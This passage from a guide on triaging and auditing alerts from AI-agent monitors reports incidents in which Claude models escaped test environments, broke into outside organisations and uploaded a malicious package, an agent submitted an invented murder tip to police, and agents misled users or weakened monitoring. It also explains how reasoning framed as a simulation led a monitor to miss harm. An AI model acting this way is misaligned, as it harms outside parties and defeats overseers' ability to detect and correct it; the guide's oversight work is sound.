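Boston and colleagues tested their version of the military scale on an agent that audits company accounts. They used 120 synthetic sets of ten documents, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of the sets, they made one version with a planted error, such as a wrong total or dates in the wrong order, and one without. The agent processed each of these 200 versions and the other 20 sets once, for a total of 220 runs.

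Eight automated evaluators, all based on fixed rules or statistics, checked the runs and produced 10,453 findings. The triage system sent 243 to people and left the other 10,210 to automated tracking. That is a 43-fold reduction, but it is very weak evidence that the right findings reached people.

Of the 243 findings, 220 came from a mistake in the test setup. The simulator counted hidden files created by macOS, so it expected 20 documents per run instead of 10, and one evaluator reported the gap once per run. The other 23 findings reflected how the agent behaved. Boston and colleagues disclose this and note that the reduction would be 445-fold without the 220, so they call 43-fold the conservative figure. But a larger reduction is better only if the discarded findings didn't matter.

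The researchers also assigned each evaluator a severity level in advance, "critical" for two and "marginal" for six, and the system looked up that level rather than judging each finding. Their full method also considers how likely a failure is and how widely it spreads, but the experiment used severity alone. The 43-fold figure therefore depends mainly on how often each evaluator fired.

The planted errors could have tested recall, but the findings looked the same in runs with and without them. The agent treated every document as an invoice, and the step meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. These two defects hid any effect of the planted errors. Picking 243 findings at random would have achieved the same reduction, and the experiment doesn't show that the filter was better than random selection at finding errors in the accounts.

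The invoice defect produced 10,057 findings. It made the agent nearly useless for its task, yet all of those findings went to automated tracking, while people received 220 findings about a single simulator mistake. Grouping by cause first would have reduced these 10,277 findings to two items, and a person should have seen both on the first day. Boston and colleagues argue that their monitoring did expose the defect, because an almost identical number of findings in every run points to a systematic fault. They sensibly recommend monitoring agents early to find such faults. But they made that diagnosis from the totals, and they already knew about the defect.

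### Severity scores from a model

A team can have a model grade the severity of each case instead of fixing one severity for each monitor. When Anthropic regraded flagged Claude Code sessions, the model scored each one from 0 to 10 on harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 0 meant a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Serious harm started at 7, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

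Users sometimes want an agent to delete production data. A single score might rate a requested deletion the same as a smaller one that nobody requested. With two scores, a team can send the unrequested deletion to a reviewer and only record the requested one. The harm scale still combines the size of the damage with whether anyone can reverse it, so a brief company-wide outage and a small permanent loss might both score 5. Neither scale covers how much time is left to act.

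Scores also depend on the examples that define them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had a model score agents' errors from 0 to 10, then converted the scores to low, medium and high. Their instructions put a wrong output in the low range and a rate limit, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, in the medium range. For an agent that audits accounts, a wrong output may be the worst possible result, while a rate limit only causes a delay. A team can copy the method but needs examples from its own work.

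Good average accuracy can hide failure in the top tier. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) compared severity scores from three frontier models with a reference, on a scale where higher levels are worse. Each model matched the reference exactly in more than 85% of cases, but all three put every level 6 case at level 4. In these cases, the agent sent something outside and a later step made the harm worse, but the models graded only the worst single action. If a team had reserved its top tier for level 6, none of the real level 6 cases would have reached it.

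The models also tended to score too high overall, mostly because they mistook harmless external actions for attacks. This is a bad combination for triage because false alerts move up the queue while the worst cases get no extra priority.

People don't always agree about harm either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared how a model and several people assessed reported AI incidents. For one topic, agreement averaged 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The study used one model, one run and only a few pairs of assessors, so it doesn't show that models assess harm better than people do. But a better model won't settle every case if people disagree this much.

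It is probably safer to have the model establish facts, such as how many records the agent deleted, whether a backup exists and whether the run is still active. A fixed rule can then choose the tier from these facts. If an alert ends up in the wrong tier, the team can see which fact or part of the rule was wrong.

### Escalation after repeated blocks

Claude Code hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, regardless of their severity. Until then, the agent gets the reason for each block and an instruction from Anthropic to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. If no user is present when the agent reaches the limit, the software ends the process.

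Sending blocks back to the agent first keeps most wrong blocks from interrupting anyone. Repeated blocks are also better evidence of a real problem than a single block. The classifier's measured rate of wrongly blocking harmless actions is 0.4%, so an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to collect twenty wrong blocks. But wrong blocks tend to cluster, since an agent may retry the same legitimate command in slightly different forms, so three in a row are weaker evidence than they seem.

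The rule treats all blocks alike. An agent that tries once to publish a company's source code, gets blocked and then finds a safer path won't reach either limit. No damage results, but the company would probably want to know about the attempt. A team that uses this rule for alerts could keep the count for ordinary blocks but notify someone after a single severe one.

### Tiers and response times at the example company

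The example company sorts its 31 daily items into three tiers:

| Tier | Items a day | Real / false | First look | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 4 | 3 / 1 | Within 10 minutes, at any hour | Software pauses the run and notifies a second person |
| Same-day | 12 | 8 / 4 | Before the end of the working day | The alert goes to the top of the next day's list |
| Weekly | 15 | 3 / 9, plus the three groups | At the weekly review | The alert stays open and its owner gets a reminder |

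The last column matters because people are sometimes asleep, in meetings or on leave. AWS recommends a time limit after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. Pausing a run is usually a good default because the company can restart it later. But pausing an agent halfway through moving a database could do more harm than letting it finish.

The reviewer spends just over two hours a day on the 16 immediate and same-day items. After seven days, the weekly tier contains 84 single alerts and three groups, which count only once because they are the same every day. These 87 items take about eleven and a half hours to review, which the reviewer can spread over the week.

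If agents run around the clock, about two-thirds of immediate alerts will arrive outside an eight-hour working day, so the company needs more than one reviewer for this tier and has to keep people on call. Treynor Sloss recommends at most two events per shift of 8 to 12 hours, so that the engineer has time to fix each problem properly and write up what happened. Four immediate alerts a day average two per 12-hour shift, which is already at that limit. If they arrive at random, about a third of shifts will get three or more.

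A team can adjust each tier's threshold to match its capacity, but alerts moved to a lower tier may be reviewed too late. The alert about the deleted customer database is in the largest group, which is in the weekly tier because everyone believes its alerts are false. If the company keeps backups for three days and the reviewer finds the deletion on the sixth day, nobody can restore the data. The monitor's broken rule is a mild problem with an easy fix, so it should go straight to whoever maintains the monitor, without waiting for the weekly review.

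Teams also tend to assign alerts higher severities over time, which is called severity inflation. A team that wants people to read its alerts has a reason to mark them urgent, and a whole category that is raised after a missed incident is hard to lower again. If a quarter of all alerts are urgent, the label no longer helps anyone decide what to read first. Limiting the average number of immediate alerts per month would force teams to compare how urgent their alerts are. A strict daily limit would be dangerous, because a bad day may bring more urgent alerts than the limit allows.

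Google's team for Bigtable, a large database service, once received so many email alerts and pages that it often missed problems that affected users. The team switched off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed the service's performance target, which gave engineers time to fix the underlying problems. The example company could likewise move a noisy category of alerts to the weekly tier for a month while someone fixes the cause, as long as the change has an end date.

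### Alerts that skip the filters

The company assigns the final tier after the verifier has finished, but some alerts can't wait that long, and a suppression or a mistake by the verifier could hide them. The monitor therefore needs a short list of alerts that go to a person immediately. These alerts skip suppression and the waiting period for grouping, and the verifier can't close them, though it can still investigate them and add what it finds.

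The list might include:

- an attempt by an agent to change monitoring, permissions or a suppression rule
- an action that requires approval but didn't have it
- a test run that reaches a system outside the test environment
- a transfer of customer records to an unknown address that is still in progress

Simple software can recognise all four without grading their severity. False alerts on the list also have to be rare, because no later step will remove them. At the example company, "Production data deleted" can go on the list only after somebody fixes its rule, which would currently page someone 180 times a day.

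AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends a broader split, in which performance problems go to automated investigation, unusual behaviour goes to human review and anything relevant to security is escalated immediately. This keeps alerts about slow agents from distracting people from a data leak, but "relevant to security" covers too much. At the example company, the broken search tool alone produces 70 alerts a day about improper access to data, all of which would be escalated immediately.

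The four immediate alerts in the example all match the list. The verifier would have passed them anyway, so the total is still 31, but skipping the verifier saves several minutes. The alert about the copied customer list stays suppressed, because the monitor still can't detect that the data was real.

### What an escalation message should contain

A person who gets an immediate alert has a few minutes to understand a run they have never seen. For the price list, a useful message might read:

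> At 14:02, an agent working for the sales team put the 2027 price list on a public web page. The page is still up, and 11 people have opened it. The user had asked the agent to "share the new prices with our partners". The file isn't marked confidential, but last year's was. You can hide the page now and restore it later. If nobody responds by 14:12, software will hide it and notify the head of sales. We haven't checked whether a search engine has copied the page.

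The message starts with what happened and whether it is still happening, because that determines how quickly the reader must act. The user's own words help the reader judge whether the agent had permission. The message also offers a specific action, states whether it can be undone, and gives the time the default takes effect. The last sentence keeps the reader from assuming that someone has already checked for copies.

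AWS recommends including a description of the action, an assessment of its impact, the history of the run and the agent's reasoning in an alert. The reasoning should come last and be labeled as the agent's own account, since a convincing excuse can mislead a person as easily as a verifier. The history can be a link, because few people will read hundreds of steps before deciding whether to hide a page.

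For common alerts, the message should also link to written instructions. Treynor Sloss reports that repairs at Google were roughly three times as fast when people had prepared such instructions in advance as when they improvised. The software should record who made each decision, what they chose and why, as AWS recommends. This includes decisions to do nothing.

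## Finding the serious alerts that the filters hid

The example company's filters turn 516 alerts a day into 31 items, a 94% reduction. If the verifier broke and closed every alert it received, only the three groups would remain, and the reduction would rise to 99.4%. A falling alert count means people have less to read, but it doesn't show that the filters work, because dropping a real alert lowers the count as much as dropping a false one.

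If reviewers find fewer real faults, say ten a day instead of 14, the agents may have improved or the filters may be hiding more of the faults. To tell which, the company needs to estimate how many faults nobody saw.

### Where the 20 faults go

| What happens to the run | Runs a day | Real faults among them |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never flags it | 4,484 | 2 |
| Its alert disappears into a group | 301 | 1 |
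| A suppression rule mutes its alert | 61 | 1 |
| The verifier closes its alert | 126 | 2 |
| Its alert reaches the reviewer | 28 | 14 |
| Total | 5,000 | 20 |

So 14 of the 20 faults reach a person. Without filters, a reviewer who picked 60 of the 516 alerts at random would see about 2 of them. With the filters, people see about seven times as many real faults and do about half the reading.

The filters also hide four faults a day from the reviewer completely. In the unfiltered queue, each of these had a 12% chance of being among the 60 alerts reviewed, so the reviewer would have seen one about every two days. That loss is small compared with the 12 extra faults the reviewer now sees each day, but the filters will tend to hide the same kinds of fault every day, and the totals give a deleted customer database the same weight as a misdirected email.

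A real company can fill in the middle column of the table from its logs, but it can fill in the right-hand column only for alerts that somebody has read, and has to estimate the rest.

### Random samples of held-back alerts

The filters hold back 488 alerts a day, 4 of them real. After finishing the queue, the reviewer has time for 29 more reviews, which take a little under four hours. If software draws those 29 at random from the 488, the reviewer will find a real alert about once every four days (29 × 4/488 = 0.24 a day).

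Reviewing a random sample of the held-back alerts gives an unbiased estimate of how many real faults the filters hide. Over 30 days the reviewer reads 870 of these alerts and finds about seven real ones, which scales up to 3.9 hidden faults a day. Because seven is a small count, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 8 a day.

A quiet week is very weak evidence. The reviewer will find nothing in almost one week out of five, even though the filters hide 28 faults every week. If $n$ random reviews turn up no real faults, the highest share of real faults that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is roughly

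$$q_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a week's 203 reviews find no faults, the upper limit on the rate of hidden faults is about 1.5%, or seven a day. The Next Web described the search of contractors' conversations, in which Anthropic's staff read 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts and found no clear misuse. By the same rule, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been concerning. Staff would have needed to sample the unflagged conversations to learn what the model had missed.

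These figures assume that the auditor recognises every real fault. An auditor who recognises half of them will find one every eight days and report half the true total, so an audit's result is better read as a minimum.

### Larger samples where loss is likelier

The 126 alerts that the verifier closes contain two real faults. A reviewer who used all 29 audits on them would find a hidden fault about every two days instead of every four. Auditing the suppressed alerts would work just as well, with one real fault in 61. Auditing the groups would be much slower, and at 29 reviews a day it would take about ten days to find the alert about the deleted customer database.

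Looking only where faults are common would leave the company knowing nothing about the groups. A compromise is to read some alerts of each kind and weight the results. Suppose the reviewer reads 15 closed alerts, 10 suppressed ones and 4 grouped ones every day for 30 days:

| Alerts | Held back | Read | Real faults found | Each find stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by the verifier | 3,780 | 450 | 7 | 8.4 | 59 |
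| Suppressed | 1,830 | 300 | 5 | 6.1 | 31 |
| In the three groups | 9,030 | 120 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

The weighted total is about 89 faults in the month, or 3 a day. Without the weights, 12 finds in 870 reviews would give an estimate of almost 7 a day, because the reviewer chose to read the alerts most likely to be real. The weighted estimate still misses the one fault a day in the groups. If the reviewer had happened to find one of those, the estimate would have been 5.5 a day.

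*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the same trade-off in testing an automated grader. When only 2% of the work has a defect, a natural sample of 100 items contains two defective ones, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample of 40 defective and 40 defect-free items gives a much steadier rate, but evaluators have to reweight it before it represents ordinary work.

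Reviewers will probably find more faults if they start with the alerts the verifier closed with the lowest confidence, but they won't learn how many faults remain among those it closed with high confidence. The verifier probably had fairly high confidence when it closed the alert about the contract sent to the wrong customer, since it had searched the mail log and found nothing. Some of the sample therefore has to stay random.

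### Runs the monitor never flagged

Sampling alerts cannot find the two faults a day that never raised one. They are among the 4,484 unflagged runs each day, and a person reviewing 29 of them a day would find a fault about every 77 days.

A cheaper way is to run the verifier on a random sample of these runs and have a person read only the ones it flags. Suppose it checks 500 unflagged runs a day, wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones and catches real faults as often as it does among alerts. The reviewer would then read about ten runs a day and find a missed fault roughly every five days. At 12 cents each, the checks would cost $60 a day. The reviewer would probably find fewer faults than this, because models tend to overlook the same ones. A few unflagged runs should therefore go directly to a person, even though the person will find nothing wrong in most of them.

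### Planted faults

A team can also plant faults and see whether they reach the reviewer. Because the team knows the right answer, it can measure recall from start to finish. If the example company plants 40 faults over a few months and 28 reach the reviewer, its recall for faults like these is probably between 55% and 82%.

Planting a test incident is the quickest way to check a suspected weakness in the filters. If the company has an agent delete a dummy database with a customer's name on it, the first attempt will show the filters hiding the alert in the largest group. By contrast, someone reading four grouped alerts a day would take about 75 days on average to find the real serious alert.

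A run planted to test the filters has to look like ordinary work. If it carries the nightly test label, the suppression rule may mute it, and the company will have tested only that rule. Somebody outside the reviewing team should also keep a list of planted runs, so that nobody calls a customer about a fake incident.

Planted faults can't show how many real faults occur, or how the filters treat a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant. In the closest published test to this, Anthropic ran its monitors over records of real incidents, the first three break-ins it had found in its security tests. Its offline monitoring flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst incident, where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings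 as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

An incident with an internal research model gave the opposite result. The monitor caught it, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. A team might have decided to hide the reasoning from its monitor if it had tested only the first incident, or to keep it if it had tested only the second. Together, the results favour running the monitor both with and without the reasoning and raising an alert if either version flags the run, although this produces more false alerts.

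Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch all these incidents. This result is less informative, because Anthropic built those monitors after the incidents to stop this sort of behaviour.

### Faults that users report

Users and outsiders sometimes report faults, and the company can check how many of these had already reached the reviewer. Suppose that in 30 days the filters pass on $n_1 = 420$ real faults, users report $n_2 = 40$, and $m = 28$ faults are on both lists. If the lists are independent, the total number of faults is about

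$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{420 \times 40}{28} = 600$$

or 20 a day, which is correct for the example company. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. The lists are unlikely to be independent, though, because a conspicuous fault is easier for both users and monitors to notice. If the overlap were 34, the estimate would fall to 494 and the company would think its filters better than they are.

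Some faults never produce a report. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented an eyewitness account of an unsolved murder during a test and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the notification email went to spam, and neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later. Companies may not notice a break-in either. When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents above, it could reach two of the three organisations that Claude models had broken into, and neither had detected anything.

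Agents can also mislead the people they work for. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. None of the agents on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. OpenAI's October report of agents weakening its monitoring suggests that routine monitoring may not catch every future case.

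Outside reports can still expose a problem that no monitor was looking for. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of the report. A company should give outsiders an easy way to report a fault and make sure a person reads the reports.

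### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic began searching its old security tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs.

Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering files for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation, and found a fourth incident among them.

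The fourth incident happened in January, about three months before the earliest of the other three. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled the machine it was supposed to attack. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented this. It then got onto the internet, broke into an outside organisation's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its computing budget ran out.

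Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included transcripts from training environments, from tests unrelated to security, and from agents that other agents had started. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

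Finding all four again is a useful but small check. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The result also covers only serious cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further incidents that Anthropic considers significantly less severe than the break-ins. In some of them, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to reach data.

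The first search failed because of what went into it. No reviewer, however careful, could have found the fourth incident in the original 141,006 runs, because it wasn't there. If $c$ is the share of faults that are in the searched material, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the recall of the two checks, then

$$\text{share of faults found} = c\,r_1 r_2$$

If a two-stage search covers 80% of the faults and each stage catches 95% of those that reach it, the search finds 72% of all faults. Making both stages perfect would raise this only to 80%. The first stage limits the second in the same way. Claude never saw the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over, so it could not catch any faults in them. Jarmak makes the same point about coding agents that choose which files to read at the start of a task, since no later step can use a file they left out.

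Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in everyday monitoring. The company had built monitoring for the agents its staff use but had largely left out tests of its models, especially those run by other organisations. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to catch events this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that led to break-ins, and even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

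The example company assumes that its monitor reads all 5,000 runs. If the sales team starts using a new agent tool that isn't connected to the monitor, its runs won't appear in the queue or in any of the audit samples. The company can catch this by comparing the runs its model provider bills for with the runs its monitor has read. This takes a few minutes a day and needs no judgment about what counts as a fault.

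### Who should audit

So far, the reviewer who clears the queue has also done the audits. That person knows the agents and can start right away, but is a poor choice to judge the filters. Every hidden fault they find is a reason to send more alerts to their own queue. They may also share the filters' mistakes, since someone who has dismissed the renamed-database group every week will probably dismiss a sample from it too. When the queue is long, the audit is the easiest work to postpone.

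RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), an opinion piece by the consultant Leigh Coney, recommends that a separate reviewer, away from the live queue, check samples of both the alerts and the events that the system cleared. Coney argues that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right, so its rare errors go unnoticed. The piece reports no test of this remedy, but the reasoning fits the decline that Anthropic measured with approval prompts.

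The *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a procedure for security teams that use AI to sort alerts, have analysts check a small random sample of automatically closed alerts from the past 24 hours and look at a particular type of alert once a week. The team also tracks how often people reverse the AI's closures. Checking within a day is sensible because it may leave time to repair any damage. But the guidelines assign the checks to the security team's ordinary analysts, and the form they fill in puts the AI's decision and confidence ahead of their own assessment. Coney suggests reviewing each case as though the system had given no decision. This is safer because an analyst who sees "closed, 98% confident" first will find it easy to agree.

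A small company can't hire a full-time auditor. It could mix the 29 audit alerts into the reviewer's queue unmarked, so the reviewer doesn't know which ones the filters held back. This would remove some of the bias, but the share of real faults in the queue would fall from almost half to about a quarter, which could make the reviewer less attentive. It would probably be better for someone from another team to read the audit sample two mornings a week and discuss doubtful cases with the reviewer afterwards. That person would get through fewer alerts but would have no stake in the answer. A second person should also recheck some of the alerts the reviewer dismissed, since Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated flags on its training environments.

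For the most serious risks, the auditor should come from outside the company, but outside reviewers differ greatly in what they can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, but reviewers who see only a company's report can't find a fault that the company missed. METR's investigation of the four break-ins has much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff have also had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team since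 15 October, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Preparing for an outside audit can reveal missing records before the auditors have read anything. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had to assemble files for somebody else. The example company could run a smaller version of this test by having an outsider request every run from a randomly chosen day once a quarter, then checking whether it can produce all 5,000.

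## Reviewing which alerts led to action

The filters don't fix broken rules, so the example company's monitor will keep raising 180 alerts a day about renamed test databases until somebody changes the rule. Audit samples show which real faults the filters hide, but to find the rules that waste people's time, the company has to look at what the reviewer did after reading each rule's alerts.

### The monthly review

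The review relies on records the reviewer makes while clearing the queue. For each alert, the reviewer notes what they did, or why they did nothing, and software adds the rule's name and the minutes spent. "Acting" should be defined narrowly, as steps such as stopping a run, undoing a change, telling the owner or removing a permission. Clicking "acknowledge" should not count, because every rule would then score close to 100%.

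At the end of the month, software computes each rule's action rate:

$$\text{action rate} = \frac{\text{alerts that a person acted on}}{\text{alerts that a person read}}$$

The denominator leaves out alerts that the filters held back, because nobody had a chance to act on them. Software then ranks the rules by the reviewer time they used, and the person running the review works down the list. For each rule they can keep it, repair it, move it to another tier, automate the response or retire it. Five of the company's rules might look like this after 30 days:

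| Rule | Raised | Read | Acted on | Reviewer time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened unusually many files | 610 | 75 | 15 (20%) | 10 hours | Move from same-day to weekly |
| Run took over twice its usual time | 60 | 60 | 0 | 8 hours | Retire |
| Test server left running | 45 | 45 | 43 (96%) | 6 hours | Automate |
| Production data deleted | 5,430 | 4 group readings | 0 | 32 minutes | Repair |
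| Agent tried to change monitoring | 2 | 2 | 0 | 16 minutes | Keep |

The first rule leads to action often enough to keep, but all 15 cases could have waited a few days. The verifier passes every alert about a slow run because the run was in fact slow, but nobody has ever needed to act on one. The reviewer turned off test servers 43 times and left two on because a colleague was using them. Software can turn them off instead, as long as it warns the server's owner first.

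The database rule is the worst of the five, but it ranks fourth because the reviewer reads its alerts as one group a week. Reading all 5,430 separately would take 724 hours. Good filters make bad rules seem to take up little of the reviewer's time, so the review also needs a list of the rules that raise the most alerts.

Starting with the worst rules is usually efficient because a few rules tend to cause most of the trouble. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert in the Mayo Clinic's patient records. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of the alerts that staff overrode (dismissed without taking the recommended action).

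### What "no action" can mean

An alert that led to no action may have been false, already resolved, or true but left its reader with nothing to do. It may also have needed action that nobody took.

When someone ignores a real alert, nobody records the mistake, because that person usually believes the alert was false. These mistakes lower the share of alerts that lead to action, just as false alerts do. A company that looks only at that share may therefore retire a good rule because people misjudged its alerts.

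Hospitals have studied how often people override alerts and whether they were right to. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescription alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that later reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Two of the studies covered drug-interaction alerts in intensive care at around the same time, and clinicians overrode about 87% in one and 92% in the other. Reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. Different criteria may explain part of that gap, but the override rates did not reflect it. All five studies that looked at harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

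A team can detect wrongly ignored alerts by having a second person reread some of the ignored ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for drug-interaction alerts in primary care, checking eight random overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts. Of the 496 overrides, 338 were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The typical rate of wrong overrides may be lower, since these clinicians overrode alerts unusually often. If a third of the dismissals under some rule are wrong, a second reader who rechecks ten of them has about a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake.

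A low action rate can also come from a badly built alert about something important, which needs repair rather than retirement. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses overrode 98% of the alerts about patients' suicidal thoughts. An expert panel found that the alert responded to diagnoses such as depression in a patient's long-term problem list, even when the patient had come in for something else, and that it offered no way to act on it directly.

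Another Mayo alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking. The technical staff found no errors in the alert's logic, and the problem became clear only through interviews. The designers had meant the alert for infection-control administrators, but it went to bedside nurses, who felt that the task was outside their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it only to the administrators.

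For the same reason, the example company should let reviewers add a sentence in their own words when they dismiss an alert. Reading hundreds of such comments is tedious, and *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise them.

### What sixty alerts without action prove

The reviewer read 60 alerts about slow runs and acted on none, but some future alert could still matter. The limit for audits that find nothing applies here too. If a share $q$ of these alerts needs action, and the alerts are independent, the chance that $n$ in a row need none is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the limit:

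$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the formula the rule of three. For 60 alerts it gives 5%, so as many as three alerts a month could deserve a response.

Whether 5% is low enough to retire the rule depends on how much harm a missed alert could do. Each alert takes eight minutes to read, so at a true rate of 5%, staff read for 160 minutes for each alert that matters. If ignoring a slow run wastes a few dollars of computing, retiring the rule is the right choice even at the upper limit. If a miss could lose a customer's data, 60 alerts without an action are far too few to justify retiring it. Showing that the true rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 alerts without an action, or more than four years at this rule's pace.

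The rule about agents that try to change monitoring has the same action rate as the slow-run rule, but with only two alerts the rate is nearly meaningless. The approximation breaks down for such small numbers, and the exact upper limit is 78%. At two alerts a month, reading them takes a little over three hours a year. If the rule catches one serious attempt in ten years and that saves 400 hours of repairs, it saves an average of 40 hours a year. Its action rate over that decade would be only 0.4%, so a review that retired every rule below 1% would remove it.

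It makes more sense to judge such a rule by whether it works. Every few months, the company can plant an attempt to change the monitoring and check that the alert reaches a person within ten minutes. Planted tests can also check rules that never fire, since either the agents may be behaving well or the rule may be broken.

### AlertGuardian

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attempt to filter alerts and repair the rules behind them, at a big internet company called Company-X in the paper. Company-X is presumably Tencent, which sponsored the study and employs four of the researchers. The company had more than 200 systems and about 200,000 alert rules. More than 70% of the systems raised at least 200 alerts a minute, and some raised tens of thousands a day without having a single failure.

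Much of this noise came from persistent and periodic alerts. Persistent alerts stay active whether or not anything is wrong, usually because a threshold is too sensitive. Periodic alerts come back on a schedule unrelated to failures, for example when a machine restarts every night.

The noise filter adds an artificial alert that fires every minute. A small model then learns which real alerts tend to occur alongside it. An alert that is active nearly all the time gets a high similarity score, and the filter drops any alert that scores 0.7 or more. The paper is less clear about how this catches periodic alerts, which are silent for most of the day. The researchers chose a small model because sending every alert to a large language model would have been too slow and expensive.

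Before the comparison, the system replaces identifiers, such as a software unit's ID, with a placeholder, so thousands of nearly identical alerts count as one kind. Without this step, the reduction was five or six percentage points smaller. But at the example company, replacing the database's name with a placeholder would again group the real deletion with the 180 false alerts.

The researchers trained the filter on six days of alerts from four services, covering games, office software, media and education, and tested it on the next three days. It removed between 93.8% and 95.5% of alerts, with an average of 94.8%. Keeping only the alerts already marked as severe removed about 84%, which left engineers with roughly three times as many alerts as the filter did.

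To measure lost alerts, Yu and colleagues used engineers' reports on 618 incidents to decide which alerts had been critical, then computed the share of those that the filter kept (recall). They show recall only in a chart, where it is higher than for two earlier research methods. For the gaming service, where the company uses the whole system, they give an F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts. Even with perfect precision, this score requires a recall of at least 85%, so the filter may have lost up to 15% of the critical alerts. The true loss may be larger, because an alert about a failure that nobody reported would count as noise.

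The second part of the system tries to reduce noise by changing the alert rules. Every half hour, language-model agents look for patterns in the noisy alerts and propose rule changes. Another agent replays each new rule on past alerts and sends it back if it would have missed a critical one, or if more than 5% of the remaining alerts are noise. After 30 failed rounds, the system keeps the old rule. The agents apparently take their labels of "critical" and "noise" from the filter. If so, the replay can't detect a critical alert that the filter has mislabelled.

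Engineers made the final decision, and accepted 375 of 1,174 proposals. Adding up the results for the four services gives:

| Proposed change | Proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rules that do the same thing | 194 | 158 (81%) |
| Combine rules about similar problems | 385 | 111 (29%) |
| Adjust a threshold | 310 | 76 (25%) |
| Add a time condition, such as ignoring a nightly restart | 285 | 30 (11%) |

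The engineers rejected two-thirds of the 1,174 changes, though all had presumably passed the replay and so looked safe on past data. They rejected time conditions most often, which Yu and colleagues attribute to workloads that vary too much for a fixed schedule. A team that copies this approach should probably start with duplicate rules and keep a person in charge of the rest.

Engineers at the gaming service adopted just under 100 changes in a system with nearly 13,000 rules, and these removed more than 50,000 false alerts a day out of about 300,000. The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21, but this before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. The noise filter alone left about 15,000 alerts a day, far too many for people to read, so a language model decides which of those need an engineer.

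### The flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

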